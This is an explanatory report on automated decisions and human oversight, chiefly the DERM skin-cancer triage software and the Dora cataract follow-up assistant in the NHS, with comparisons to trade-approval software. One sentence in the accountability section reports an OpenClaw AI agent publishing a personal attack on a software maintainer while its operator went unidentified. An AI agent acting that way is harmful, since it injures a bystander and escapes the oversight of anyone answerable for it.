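# Automated decisions in hospital discharge and trade approval, and who answers for them

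## Automated decisions, human review and accountability

An automated decision is one that takes effect without a person first reviewing that particular case. Hospitals, health insurers and brokers all make such decisions, or come close to it. Some hospitals let software close a patient's referral, some insurers use software to forecast when a patient should leave a nursing home, and electronic brokers let software accept or refuse orders. The software need not be artificial intelligence. Fixed rules and ordinary programmed logic also count, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. All of these systems raise the questions of when an organisation can safely leave the person out and who answers for a wrong decision.

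Organisations automate for practical reasons. Clinics have queues, and in some places there is nobody to do the work. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software reads chest X-rays because radiologists are scarce. The product's main attraction is that it runs without a trained reader on site. In markets, prices move within fractions of a second, so a broker whose staff spent a minute on each order would send many of them after the price had changed. Automation also saves money in both fields, since one more case takes minutes of a specialist's paid time but adds almost nothing to the cost of running the software. A fixed program has the further advantage of treating the same facts the same way every time, but this also means that a fault repeats in every matching case until someone notices.

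### The steps of a discharge and of a trade

People use "discharge" for different events. When doctors decide that a patient on a ward no longer needs a hospital bed, the team arranges her medicines, transport and follow-up, a clinician writes a summary for her family doctor, and she goes home. An outpatient may never have had a bed. Her family doctor refers her, and the hospital assesses her, sometimes from photographs alone. If the hospital finds nothing to treat, it writes to both of them and closes the referral. In both cases the hospital's responsibility for the patient ends, which is discharge in the strict sense.

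The other use concerns payment for care after a hospital stay. Many older patients need post-acute care, meaning rehabilitation or nursing, often in a skilled nursing facility. The insurer agrees to pay for a certain number of days, reviews the case, and then sets a date after which it will stop paying. The patient may stay on if she can pay for herself or wins an appeal. Otherwise the end of payment is in effect a discharge, even though nobody has formally discharged her.

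Trading software can give approval at three successive stages. It may first approve the customer, deciding from her stated income and experience which products she may trade, as approval bots did at Robinhood, a US broker. It may then approve the order through a pre-trade check, an automatic test against limits on size, price or capital before the order reaches the market. The third stage is trade acceptance, when a dealer, broker or platform accepts the trade as binding. Cash and securities change hands later, at settlement. A mistake at the first stage can give an unprepared customer access to risky products, a mistake at the second can cost the broker a fortune in minutes, and a mistake at the third can leave it unclear whether a contract exists.

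### How much the software decides

A family doctor might send a hospital photographs of a patient's worrying mole, and a customer might order 5,000 shares through a broker's app.

In decision support, software makes a recommendation and a person decides. For example, software rates a mole as harmless, and a dermatologist studies the same photographs and decides whether to sign the discharge letter. At a broker, software flags an unusually large order, and someone on the trading desk releases or cancels it.

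When an automated decision is checked later, it takes effect before anyone reviews it. The hospital sends the discharge letter at once, and over the following week a dermatologist goes through the cleared cases and recalls anyone the software should have kept. A clinician's check of a case that software has already judged harmless is called a second read, and it matters a good deal whether it comes before or after the letter. The broker also fills the order immediately, and its risk staff review the day's trades in the evening. The later check probably helps the patient much more than the broker. The hospital can telephone a patient after a week, usually before the delay has done much damage, but an executed trade already binds the firm, and the whole loss may have happened before anyone opens the report.

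In the third arrangement, nobody looks at the individual case before or after the decision unless the patient comes back or the customer complains. Staff may still watch totals, such as how many patients the software clears and how many of them later turn out to have cancer. Monitoring the system this way can lead to later improvements, but it doesn't help a patient whose letter has already gone out unless someone traces her.

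The American Medical Association (AMA), which publishes the billing codes US doctors use, makes similar distinctions. Its *CPT Appendix S* divides autonomous medical software into three levels. At Level I, in an earlier and shorter AMA wording, the software draws a conclusion and offers options, but a physician must act before anything happens. At Level II, the software starts the action and leaves an opportunity to stop it, for example through an alert. At Level III, the action starts and continues unless a physician intervenes. The label "autonomous" therefore covers much of what others would call decision support. Even at Level III, the AMA assumes that a physician reviews the software's performance, typically over a series of interventions, so the scheme has no level for unmonitored software.

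Decisions are harder to classify when a reviewer signs everything. Formally, her review makes the system decision support, but under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is still solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The rules took effect on 5 February 2026, and Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes them as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, reports evidence that organisations apply the test inconsistently. The EDPS would resolve doubtful cases with a presumption that organisations should treat a system as if it ran on its own when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

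### How often a tool clears the wrong person

Whether a hospital can do without the dermatologist depends partly on how often the software is wrong, which medicine has standard ways to measure. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who don't have the disease, and it is the measure closest to what a patient being discharged wants to know.

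Suppose that 1,000 people with suspicious moles go through a tool with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 60%, and that 50 of them have cancer. (The figures are invented, for the arithmetic.)

| | Has cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags | 48 | 380 |
| Software clears | 2 | 570 |

The software clears 572 people, of whom 570 are healthy, so the negative predictive value is 570/572, or about 99.7%. In a clinic where 200 in every 1,000 people have cancer, the same software misses 8 cancers and clears 480 healthy people, so the negative predictive value drops to 98.4%. A cleared patient there is more than four times as likely to have cancer as one in the first group.

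A high negative predictive value can also be nearly worthless. If one patient in 100 has the disease, a tool that clears everybody has a negative predictive value of 99% and a sensitivity of zero. Anyone judging a discharge tool therefore also needs to know its sensitivity and which patients the figures came from.

The same reasoning applies to a pre-trade check, which stops some mistaken orders and lets through some sound ones. Tightening the limit catches more mistakes but also holds up more legitimate orders. Someone at the hospital or the broker has to choose the balance between the two kinds of error, or accept the supplier's setting, because the software cannot determine what balance is acceptable. That choice is one place to look when establishing later who is responsible.

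### Why a reviewer may miss the error

Meaningful human review is a check of an individual case by a person with the information, time and authority to change the outcome. The EDPS, following work by Sterz and colleagues, adds that the reviewer must have intentions that fit the role. For example, a reviewer whose managers reward volume may never object to a decision, even with full authority to do so.

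These conditions can go unmet for ordinary reasons. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and advisers could override the result. According to the EDPS, the advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a book on law and technology, discusses a reviewer who handles 300 of a system's proposals a day, which allows 96 seconds for each over eight hours without a break.

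More time would not remove the problem, because people also defer to machines. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Dratsch and colleagues measured it by giving 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the readers believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. The share for very experienced readers fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had staged the system, and it erred far more often than a hospital would be likely to tolerate, so the percentages are a poor guide to any real clinic, but the finding that wrong suggestions make readers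 less accurate is harder to dismiss.

Training does not seem to stop clinicians from following wrong AI advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors did significantly worse. Explanations can also make wrong advice more harmful. The EDPS cites an experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong advice on antidepressants lowered accuracy when it came with a simple rationale.

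The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If software assesses moles better than the person checking it, some of that person's corrections will be mistakes. A second read may still be worthwhile, but the hospital has to show that it improves results.

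### Accountability, liability and the gap

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator or a court. The forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) stresses that the forum must be entitled to the explanation. An explanation that a hospital was free to withhold does not meet that standard.

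Liability is narrower than accountability: it is a legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes it as the allocation of fault after the event. Either can exist without the other. A broker can pay a customer to settle her claim without telling her what its software did. A hospital can open its records, explain a missed cancer and change its procedure, and owe nothing because everyone took reasonable care. In practice people confuse the two. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, finds that legal liability, clinical responsibility, hospital governance and suppliers' duties are all under-specified. It mentions 12 missed diagnoses of pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) for which the division of responsibility stayed unclear.

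An accountability gap is a situation in which a decision causes harm and no person or organisation can be made to explain it, correct it or pay for it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, describes the philosophical version, starting from the premise that people can fairly bear responsibility only for what they know about and control. An ordinary machine's manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator takes responsibility by switching it on, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the manual. A machine that keeps learning in use has no reliable manual. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to an office tower's traffic and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, which its maker could not have predicted. He argues that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can justly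 be blamed.

One of his examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images. In a footnote he rejects the idea of having an expert verify each diagnosis, because a clinic with an expert to spare would not need the software. But an expert could check a sample instead. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives a tenth of the decision logs as an example, and checking that share would still save most of the work. However, it would leave the diagnoses of nine in ten patients unchecked, so his point still holds for each of those patients.

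His explanation also fits only some of the systems in hospitals and markets. A pre-trade check is usually a fixed rule that an engineer can read line by line. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that companies and bureaucracies produced responsibility gaps long before machines could learn, through what political theorists call the problem of many hands. In the case of the mole, a supplier trained the software, a regulator cleared it, a hospital manager chose which patients it would see, and a nurse took the photographs. If each did an acceptable job, the patient whose cancer was missed may find nobody whose conduct was bad enough to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that victims are then less likely to be compensated and the people involved have less reason to take care.

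A reviewer in name only makes the accountability gap worse, because she appears to fill it. Loi and Spielkamp describe a recruiter who relies on software to rate applicants. She is poorly trained and short of time, and her managers want her to use the software. When asked for her reasons, she answers truthfully but inadequately, because she does not know that the software is unsuited to the post. Punishing her would not produce accountability either. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a failure she could not have prevented. A related legal argument is that a clinician can become a "liability sink". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* maintains that under EU and Indian data protection law the organisation remains accountable, whatever its reviewer approved. It also concedes that no court has yet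 divided responsibility between the party that an AI agent (a system that takes actions towards a user's goal) acts for and the person who reviews the agent's proposals.

Contracts then shift the risk between parties. A supplier can cap what it will pay the hospital, or require a clinician to check every output, so that a missed check becomes the hospital's fault. A broker's terms can make the customer bear a loss. Nguyen and colleagues list disclaimers and terms of service among the ways organisations deflect blame. But *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* notes that liability also depends on the law of negligence, product liability and each party's part in causing the harm. The patient, moreover, usually has no contract with the supplier.

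Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible. They used 15 papers and 27 interviews to draw up a list of 20 conditions that produce this result, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. One OpenClaw agent had published a personal attack on a software maintainer, and its operator could not be identified for more than a week. Hospitals and brokers, by contrast, have licences, addresses and regulators, so a victim can usually find an organisation to complain to. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that accountability is impossible only while the arrangement lasts. A hospital that cannot say who answers for a discharge can name someone before it starts using the software, and give that person the power to turn it off.

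## Discharging outpatients without a doctor: DERM and Dora in the NHS

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics, is software that classifies magnified photographs of suspicious skin lesions. Hospitals in the NHS, the UK's public health service, use it to sort patients urgently referred by their family doctors for possible skin cancer. At some of these hospitals, a patient whose lesions DERM classes as harmless gets a discharge letter without a dermatologist reviewing the case.

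Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reports that all 18 NHS trusts (the bodies that run hospitals) in South East England are introducing DERM from autumn 2026, in a three-year programme that covers another nine million people. Twenty-five trusts in England already used it. Skin Analytics reports more than 250,000 patients assessed and more than 25,000 cancers found.

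Long queues explain the interest in these systems. UK dermatology departments receive about a million referrals a year from primary care, about 60% of them urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer. Only 6% of the urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, according to *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use* from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to adopt. Dermatologists working through the urgent list therefore spend most of their time on people who don't have skin cancer, while patients with severe eczema or psoriasis wait.

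### The pathway at Chelsea and Westminster

Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London started using DERM in 2022. During the pilot, a Skin Analytics dermatologist reviewed every case that DERM had marked for discharge (Skin Analytics case study, 2024). The hospital then dropped this step. In December 2024 it announced that it was discharging patients with benign lesions "without validation by a dermatologist" (Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust, *Trust expands use of regulated AI to safely speed up patient access*, 2024).

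A family doctor refers the patient to the urgent pathway, and the hospital texts her a link to a questionnaire about her medical history. Some patients leave the DERM route at this stage. Chelsea and Westminster NHS Foundation Trust's patient leaflet, *Teledermatology Rapid Access Clinic*, asks anyone with more than three lesions, a lesion on genital skin or a condition that prevents consent to contact the appointments team. DERM's terms of use exclude many more patients. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) lists the exclusions: patients under 18, open ulcers, lesions wider than 15 millimetres, lesions under hair, tattoos, scars or nails, lesions on the palms or soles, and lesions already biopsied. At the two hospitals studied, Birmingham and West Suffolk, dermatologists assessed about a quarter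 of patients without DERM.

At the appointment, the patient sees a medical photographer, not a doctor. The photographer takes a general view and a close-up, then photographs the lesion through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens that rests on the skin. DERM analyses only this last picture and gives it one of seven labels. Three are cancers: melanoma, which is the deadliest, squamous cell carcinoma, and basal cell carcinoma, which is usually the least dangerous. Three more are conditions that are precancerous or hard to tell from cancer (Bowen's disease, actinic keratosis and atypical mole), and the seventh is benign.

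DERM gives a lesion the most dangerous label whose threshold it crosses, even if another diagnosis is more likely. For example, it labels a lesion melanoma if it crosses the melanoma threshold, even if the lesion is probably a harmless wart-like growth. The company set the thresholds to meet sensitivity targets of at least 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and 90% for basal cell carcinoma and the precancerous conditions. Someone therefore decided in advance that missing one in ten cases of the milder diseases was tolerable.

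If DERM labels every lesion benign, the patient receives a letter with advice on watching her skin, and her care returns to her family doctor. Any other label sends the photographs and history to a hospital dermatologist, who may still discharge her, book a biopsy or call her in. A doctor therefore checks every result except an all-benign one. The hospital says this frees over 35% of dermatologist appointments. Skin Analytics' *Autonomous AI*, using a model based on pilot numbers, gives a total discharge rate of 54%, with 36% discharged by DERM and 18% by the hospital's doctors. The modelled rates for the alternatives are 49% for DERM with a human check and 37% for dermatologists working from photographs alone.

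After discharge, safety depends on the patient noticing a change. Julia Schofield, a dermatologist who advises the NHS outpatient programme, writes in NHS England's *Exploring the future* that it is essential that the trust text patients six months after discharge. The message should prompt them to check the lesion and explain how to come back. The only follow-up the Chelsea leaflet describes after a benign result is the letter.

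### Certification and NICE's conditions

UK and European rules sort medical devices into classes by risk. DERM was in the lowest, Class I, until June 2022, when it gained a UK Class IIa mark after an outside body examined the company's evidence and quality controls. It now also has a European Class III mark, the highest class, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. Since February 2024, NHS England has required one of these marks for any software that makes diagnostic decisions alone.

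These marks allow a hospital to use DERM but don't settle whether it should. NICE conditionally approved its use in 2025. Under NICE's *Recommendations*, hospitals may use DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence, and NICE may withdraw the guidance if that work stalls. DERM's accuracy must be monitored regularly. After the three years, NICE will decide whether the NHS can adopt it routinely. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged. NHS England has meanwhile moved further towards automation. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* quotes NHS England's December 2025 guidance as advising trusts to go autonomous "once there is local confidence in implementation practices".

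NICE made an exception for patients with black or brown skin. A healthcare professional must review every one of their cases, because nearly all the evidence comes from white patients. In the data from Birmingham and West Suffolk, Thomas and colleagues had final diagnoses for just 94 lesions in people with the two darkest skin types, and only one was a cancer of the three main kinds. DERM flagged it, but one cancer is too few to estimate sensitivity. DERM also cannot be used on the palms, on the soles or under the nails, where patients with darker skin are most likely to develop melanoma.

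The exception also works only if staff record the patient's skin type. At Birmingham this was optional, and staff left it blank for 63% of lesions in the first part of the study and 35% in the second. A hospital that sends DERM's discharges out unchecked would need to record skin type much more often, because a blank field could lead to a patient being discharged by letter without the review they should have had.

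### What second readers caught

The best evidence on DERM's mistakes comes from hospitals that kept a second read. Usually, a consultant dermatologist under contract to Skin Analytics reviewed the photographs and history of each patient DERM had marked for discharge. If the consultant agreed, the discharge went ahead. Otherwise, the case went to the hospital's own dermatologists, who could still discharge the patient. The arrangement as a whole was decision support because this check came before the discharge letter.

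The Department of Health and Social Care commissioned an evaluation at four sites, including Chelsea and Westminster. According to NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, the second readers overturned 36% of DERM's proposed discharges (754 cases). Hospital dermatologists then discharged 307 of those. Seven of the overturned cases were cancers, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinomas.

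A team at Salford Royal Hospital followed all 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed there in its first three months, from November 2024 (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026, *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*). Salford has a person check every discharge that DERM proposes. Dermatologists reviewed 311 cases in which DERM had suggested a diagnosis, discharged 231 and called in the other 80. Of those 80, 35 had biopsies, which found one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas. DERM had labelled all four cancers benign, and without the check the four patients would have received a reassuring letter.

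The table shows these results alongside the earlier ones from Birmingham and West Suffolk, where Skin Analytics switched versions of DERM in April 2022. Each rate in the last column is one published count divided by another.

| | Cases checked | Overturned | Cancers found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, older version | 1,561 | 583 (37%) | 12 | 1 in 130 |
| Thomas and colleagues, newer version | 1,783 | 734 (41%) | 0 | none |
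| NIHR ARC KSS | about 2,090 | 754 (36%) | 7 | 1 in 300 |
| Earnshaw and colleagues | 311 | 80 (26%) | 4 | 1 in 78 |

With only four cancers, the Salford rate could easily have been half or double by chance. Still, the table gives a rough idea of what a second read achieves. NICE's *The technologies* puts the company's charge for a second read at £17 a case. At that price, the readers in the government evaluation would have cost about £5,000 for each cancer they found, excluding the hospital's time on the 754 cases they sent back. That looks expensive for a small basal cell carcinoma, which the patient could probably have had removed some months later, but it would be cheap for a melanoma.

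Readers who overturned DERM's decisions were sometimes right to do so even when the lesion was not cancer. Of the 770 lesions at Birmingham that should have gone to a dermatologist, the newer version of DERM labelled 97 as benign. None of the 97 was a cancer, but all were precancerous or atypical.

Thomas and colleagues concluded from the newer version's clean record that hospitals could safely drop the second read. Some of them worked for Skin Analytics, and Thomas, a consultant at Chelsea and Westminster, sits on the company's clinical advisory board. A published reply by Anderson, Lo and Guitera, *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (2024), argued that the record was too clean. The share of patients with a recorded cancer fell from 15.9% to 8.0% at Birmingham when the new version arrived, and from 15.5% to 9.7% at West Suffolk.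 A software update could not have changed how many patients had cancer, and Anderson and colleagues suspected that many from the later period were still waiting for a biopsy or its result when data collection ended, and so were counted as cancer-free. They also objected that Thomas's paper did not break down why a quarter of the patients had bypassed DERM, since leaving out ambiguous cases would make the results look better.

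Their explanation for the drop is plausible, but they could not check it. Even if none of the 1,783 cases was a cancer, that result is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 600. DERM did miss cancers in later data.

### How DERM compares with dermatologists

A hospital that drops the second read needs to know whether DERM is at least as good as the doctor it replaces. Supporters most often cite a figure from NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a white paper by the consultancy Edge Health. It covers 33,693 lesions that DERM assessed between April 2022 and January 2024. DERM's negative predictive value for melanoma was 99.8%, meaning that 99.8% of the lesions it did not label melanoma were something else. Edge Health's estimate for dermatologists who saw patients face to face was 98.9%.

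These data show a gap, but there are reasons to be cautious about it. The dermatologists' figure comes from two studies covering 1,714 lesions in total. Edge Health gathered 19 face-to-face studies, but only these two had a melanoma rate similar to that of DERM's patients, which a fair comparison requires. No study of dermatologists working from photographs, the closest alternative to DERM, had a similar rate. The range of likely scores is also narrow, because only 2.5% of DERM's lesions were melanomas. A rule that never labelled any lesion a melanoma would have scored 97.5%.

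The definition of a negative is a bigger problem. It includes every lesion with a label other than melanoma, even the many that DERM called squamous or basal cell carcinoma and sent to a dermatologist, so the 99.8% doesn't measure how reliable a discharge would be. DERM labelled 59 of the 835 melanomas as something else. Of these, 19 had another worrying label and would have reached a dermatologist anyway. The other 40 had no such label, so an autonomous pathway would have discharged those patients unless another lesion prevented it. On this count, DERM would have caught about 95% of melanomas. Seventeen of the 40 were melanomas in situ, still confined to the top layer of the skin, but ten were of the superficial spreading type and one was nodular, a type that tends to grow fast.

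Doctors make mistakes too. Edge Health found 106 lesions that DERM had labelled melanoma but the hospital's dermatologists had judged benign from photographs. All 106 patients eventually had biopsies and the right care, some after a delay. The dermatologists had marked four of the lesions for discharge, and those patients came in only because they had another suspicious lesion.

In the Salford study, Earnshaw and colleagues report a negative predictive value of 88% for dermatologists and 85% for DERM, far below the white paper's 99.8%. Most of the difference from the white paper arises because the Salford figures cover only lesions that a dermatologist found worrying enough to biopsy, about four in ten of which were cancers. Neither Salford figure therefore applies to the ordinary patient on the urgent pathway.

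In the same biopsied group, DERM's sensitivity was 95.3%, against 88.5% for the dermatologists. That comparison is unfair to the dermatologists because Earnshaw and colleagues counted only the first diagnosis on the request form, and a dermatologist who wrote down something harmless had still ordered the biopsy that found the cancer. DERM named the exact disease in 28.6% of biopsied lesions and dermatologists in 61.6%, partly because DERM reports the worst plausible label by design. A dermatologist who sees "melanoma" on the screen may not know that. Earnshaw and colleagues worry about automation bias and suggest showing doctors only whether a lesion looks malignant, premalignant or benign.

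Three lesions that DERM had labelled actinic keratosis also turned out to be cancers, one of them an invasive melanoma. At Salford that label leads to a clinic appointment, so dermatologists saw all three patients. Other hospitals treat the label as less urgent. DERM's safety therefore depends partly on what each hospital does with each label, and findings from one hospital may not apply at another.

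### Why the true miss rate is unknown

None of these studies has a complete count of cancers. Hospitals biopsy suspicious lesions, so they know how many cancers DERM flagged. But if DERM and a second reader both classify a lesion as harmless, nobody biopsies it, and it enters the data as a healthy case. If it was a cancer, it is missing from the total, and DERM's sensitivity looks higher than it is.

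Nobody can close the gap completely, because it would be unethical to biopsy thousands of people who almost certainly have nothing wrong. Thomas and colleagues point out that studies of dermatologists have the same weakness. Researchers instead look for patients who come back with the same lesion. Thomas and colleagues and the government evaluation both checked for returns within six months, and neither found a discharged patient who had come back in that time with a missed cancer.

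Six months of follow-up is probably too short. Edge Health identified 24 lesions that DERM had assessed and a dermatologist had discharged, and that patients brought back an average of 16 months later. They included one melanoma, four squamous cell carcinomas and six basal cell carcinomas. Some may have been harmless when first assessed and changed later, so it is hard to say how many were errors. Patients can also move away, go to another hospital or die of something else, so the cancer is never matched to the original photograph.

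Dropping the second read widens the gap. The seven cancers in the government evaluation and the four at Salford came to light because a doctor disagreed with DERM. The 40 melanomas in the white paper must also have reached a biopsy, most likely in the same way. A hospital that drops the second read loses this information just when it starts to depend on DERM alone. Its recorded miss rate may well fall as a result, and a manager could easily mistake that for an improvement. NICE's price list includes a discount for hospitals that share biopsy results with the company. This helps with monitoring, but the patients whom DERM clears mostly have no biopsy to share. The hospital would learn more by regularly checking a sample of these patients.

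The University of Southampton's *REAL-DERM* study, in up to 16 NHS trusts, may provide better comparisons. About half the trusts will use DERM, some of them autonomously, and the others will assess patients without it. The researchers will look at safety, accuracy, waiting times and whether DERM works equally well across skin tones.

### Ten thousand referrals

Suppose DERM assesses 10,000 urgent referrals and 6% of the patients have cancer, as in the national figures, so 600 have cancer and 9,400 don't. Suppose also that its sensitivity is 97%, as Chelsea and Westminster reports, and its specificity is 74%, close to the 73% that Thomas and colleagues measured for benign lesions at Birmingham.

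| | Has cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERM flags | 582 | 2,444 | 3,026 |
| DERM clears | 18 | 6,956 | 6,974 |

The negative predictive value is 6,956 divided by 6,974, or about 99.7%. A patient with a discharge letter has roughly a 1 in 387 chance of having cancer, down from about 1 in 17 when her family doctor referred her.

(Real hospitals clear fewer people than this. The exclusions remove many patients before DERM sees them, and one suspicious lesion keeps a patient in the system even if her other two are harmless.)

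A supporter of DERM can read the table as a success. Almost 7,000 people are quickly told that they are fine, and that is correct 997 times in 1,000. Dermatologists can concentrate on 3,026 patients, nearly a fifth of whom have cancer. Dermatologists miss cancers too. Skin Analytics cites a review by Cochrane, a network that pools medical studies, which found that dermatologists working from photographs miss fewer than 7% of skin cancers. A rate just under 7% would mean missing cancer in about 40 of these 600 patients, more than twice as many as the 18 DERM missed.

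A critic can point out that the same 18 are people with cancer whom the hospital has told not to worry, and who may therefore wait longer before going back to a doctor. If DERM assessed all of the roughly 600,000 urgent referrals a year with the same results, there would be about 1,080 such people annually. The critic can also argue that the choice is between DERM alone and DERM with a second reader, who would catch at least some of the 18. Cochrane's 7% is then irrelevant, because nobody proposes relying on a dermatologist without DERM.

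The 99.7% is also a very poor measure of how good DERM is. If uncounted missed cancers mean that its true sensitivity is only 90%, DERM would clear 60 people with cancer instead of 18. That is more than three times as many, but the negative predictive value would fall only from 99.7% to 99.1%, a difference few readers of a press release would notice.

### The dermatologists' objections and the company's replies

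In December 2022, the British Association of Dermatologists, the specialty's professional body, published an open letter attacking the use of AI in urgent referrals. The letter did not name Skin Analytics, but the company believed it was the target and replied point by point in its *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022).

The association argued that studies had overestimated AI's accuracy because they did not cover the full range of more than 2,000 skin diseases seen in clinical practice, and that AI would miss rare cancers. The company replied that DERM only has to separate lesions that need attention from those that don't, and that its results came from ordinary NHS clinics. Its newest version had caught all 161 skin cancers at Birmingham and all 62 at West Suffolk. A footnote added that the company did not claim perfect sensitivity in general, and its own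 monitoring now shows a sensitivity of about 98%. Thomas and colleagues' data give slight support to the association's concern about rare cancers. Of the 19 in the data, DERM flagged 16 and labelled three benign. One of the three was a lymphoma visible on the skin. The other two were melanoma deposits under the skin with nothing visible on the surface, and a review panel decided that they should never have gone to DERM.

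The association also argued in its letter that a consultant must still confirm every benign result, and that the law required a specialist team to see urgent patients. Skin Analytics said it knew of no such law. It had introduced the second read to reassure its partner hospitals and intended to remove it. NHS England's later guidance has largely settled this dispute in the company's favour. The association's argument that urgent referrals had grown faster at hospitals with AI was weak, because two of the five trusts in its table had never used DERM and Chelsea's figures dated from before it started using DERM.

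The association had a stronger argument when it asked why hospitals needed DERM if dermatologists could look at the photographs themselves. NIHR ARC KSS estimated that DERM returned £1.70 for every £1 spent in hospitals, or £2.00 without the second read, while using photographs without DERM could return £2.50. The evaluators warned that the £2.50 figure was probably too high because their data on photographs came disproportionately from the best-run services. DERM also saved more of the dermatologists' time, which may matter more than money when hospitals can't fill dermatology posts. At the time of a 2021 review, 24% of consultant dermatologist posts in England were vacant.

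The company's strongest reply was that some people in the queue have undiagnosed cancers, so a hospital that refuses to use DERM because it might miss a few cancers could harm others by keeping them waiting. This argument works only if DERM shortens the wait, and the evidence for that is mixed. Skin Analytics reports that West Suffolk went from seeing about 20% of urgent patients within two weeks to 95%, but other changes at the hospital over those seven months may have contributed. *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times*, by Carson, Fleming and colleagues, examined public data from 24 trusts before and after they introduced AI triage. It found no consistent improvement in the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis, with some trusts doing better and others worse. DERM may still free up doctors' time for other patients. Skin Analytics'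 *NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks* (2026) suggests this, citing 62% more dermatologist capacity from an evaluation at Chelsea. But a hospital that accepts some missed cancers in order to shorten its queues should check that this is happening.

The British Association of Dermatologists has since softened its position. Its *Dermatologists call for AI roadmap to help tackle UK’s most common cancer* (2025) asks for clearer regulation, more diverse data and better training, and the chair of the association's AI working party says she is keen to see whether AI can safely reduce referrals. Many clinicians and patients seem to take a similar view. In the government evaluation, 85% of the patients surveyed rated the service good or very good and 13% were uncomfortable with AI helping to decide their diagnosis, but a second reader was checking the software's decisions for those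 patients. Staff and patients found that reassuring, and some staff did not want to lose it. Given their four cancers, Earnshaw and colleagues think that removing the human check may be premature.

On the present evidence, DERM alone probably misses few dangerous cancers, and may miss no more than a dermatologist looking at the same photographs. But it very likely misses more than DERM and a dermatologist together. A hospital with enough dermatologists therefore has little reason to use DERM alone, but one whose patients would otherwise wait months might reasonably do so, provided it keeps looking for the cancers DERM has missed.

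### Dora and the cataract patients

Dora, an automated voice assistant, makes a similar decision by telephone. It calls patients about three weeks after cataract surgery, asks about their symptoms and recommends either discharge or a further review. Most patients recover without trouble, but a few have a complication that can damage their sight if untreated.

*Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant conducting telemedicine* (Meinert et al., 2024) reports a trial of an early version, Dora R1, at two UK teaching hospitals. The researchers recruited 225 patients between September 2021 and January 2022 and analysed 202 of the calls. An ophthalmologist listened to each call live, separately assessed five symptoms and decided whether the patient needed to be seen. No patient depended on Dora alone, so the trial tested Dora's decisions but not the effects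 of using it unsupervised.

Dora was judged against ophthalmologists' opinions, whereas the skin cancer studies used biopsies. Its sensitivity was 94% and its specificity 86%. The published figures imply that the ophthalmologists wanted to see 71 of the 202 patients again, and that Dora identified 67 of them and recommended discharge for the other four. When the hospital called those four back, none needed further review. Dora also erred on the side of caution by recommending review for about 18 patients whom the ophthalmologists would have discharged, a fairly modest number.

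Agreement with a doctor is a limited test, though. Dora recommended discharge for 117 patients, and 11 of them later had an unexpected change in their care. The ophthalmologists had also recommended discharge for all 11. Meinert and colleagues treat this as reassuring, since Dora did no worse than the specialists. It also suggests that a telephone call three weeks after surgery misses some problems whoever makes it, and that a second listener would not have helped those patients.

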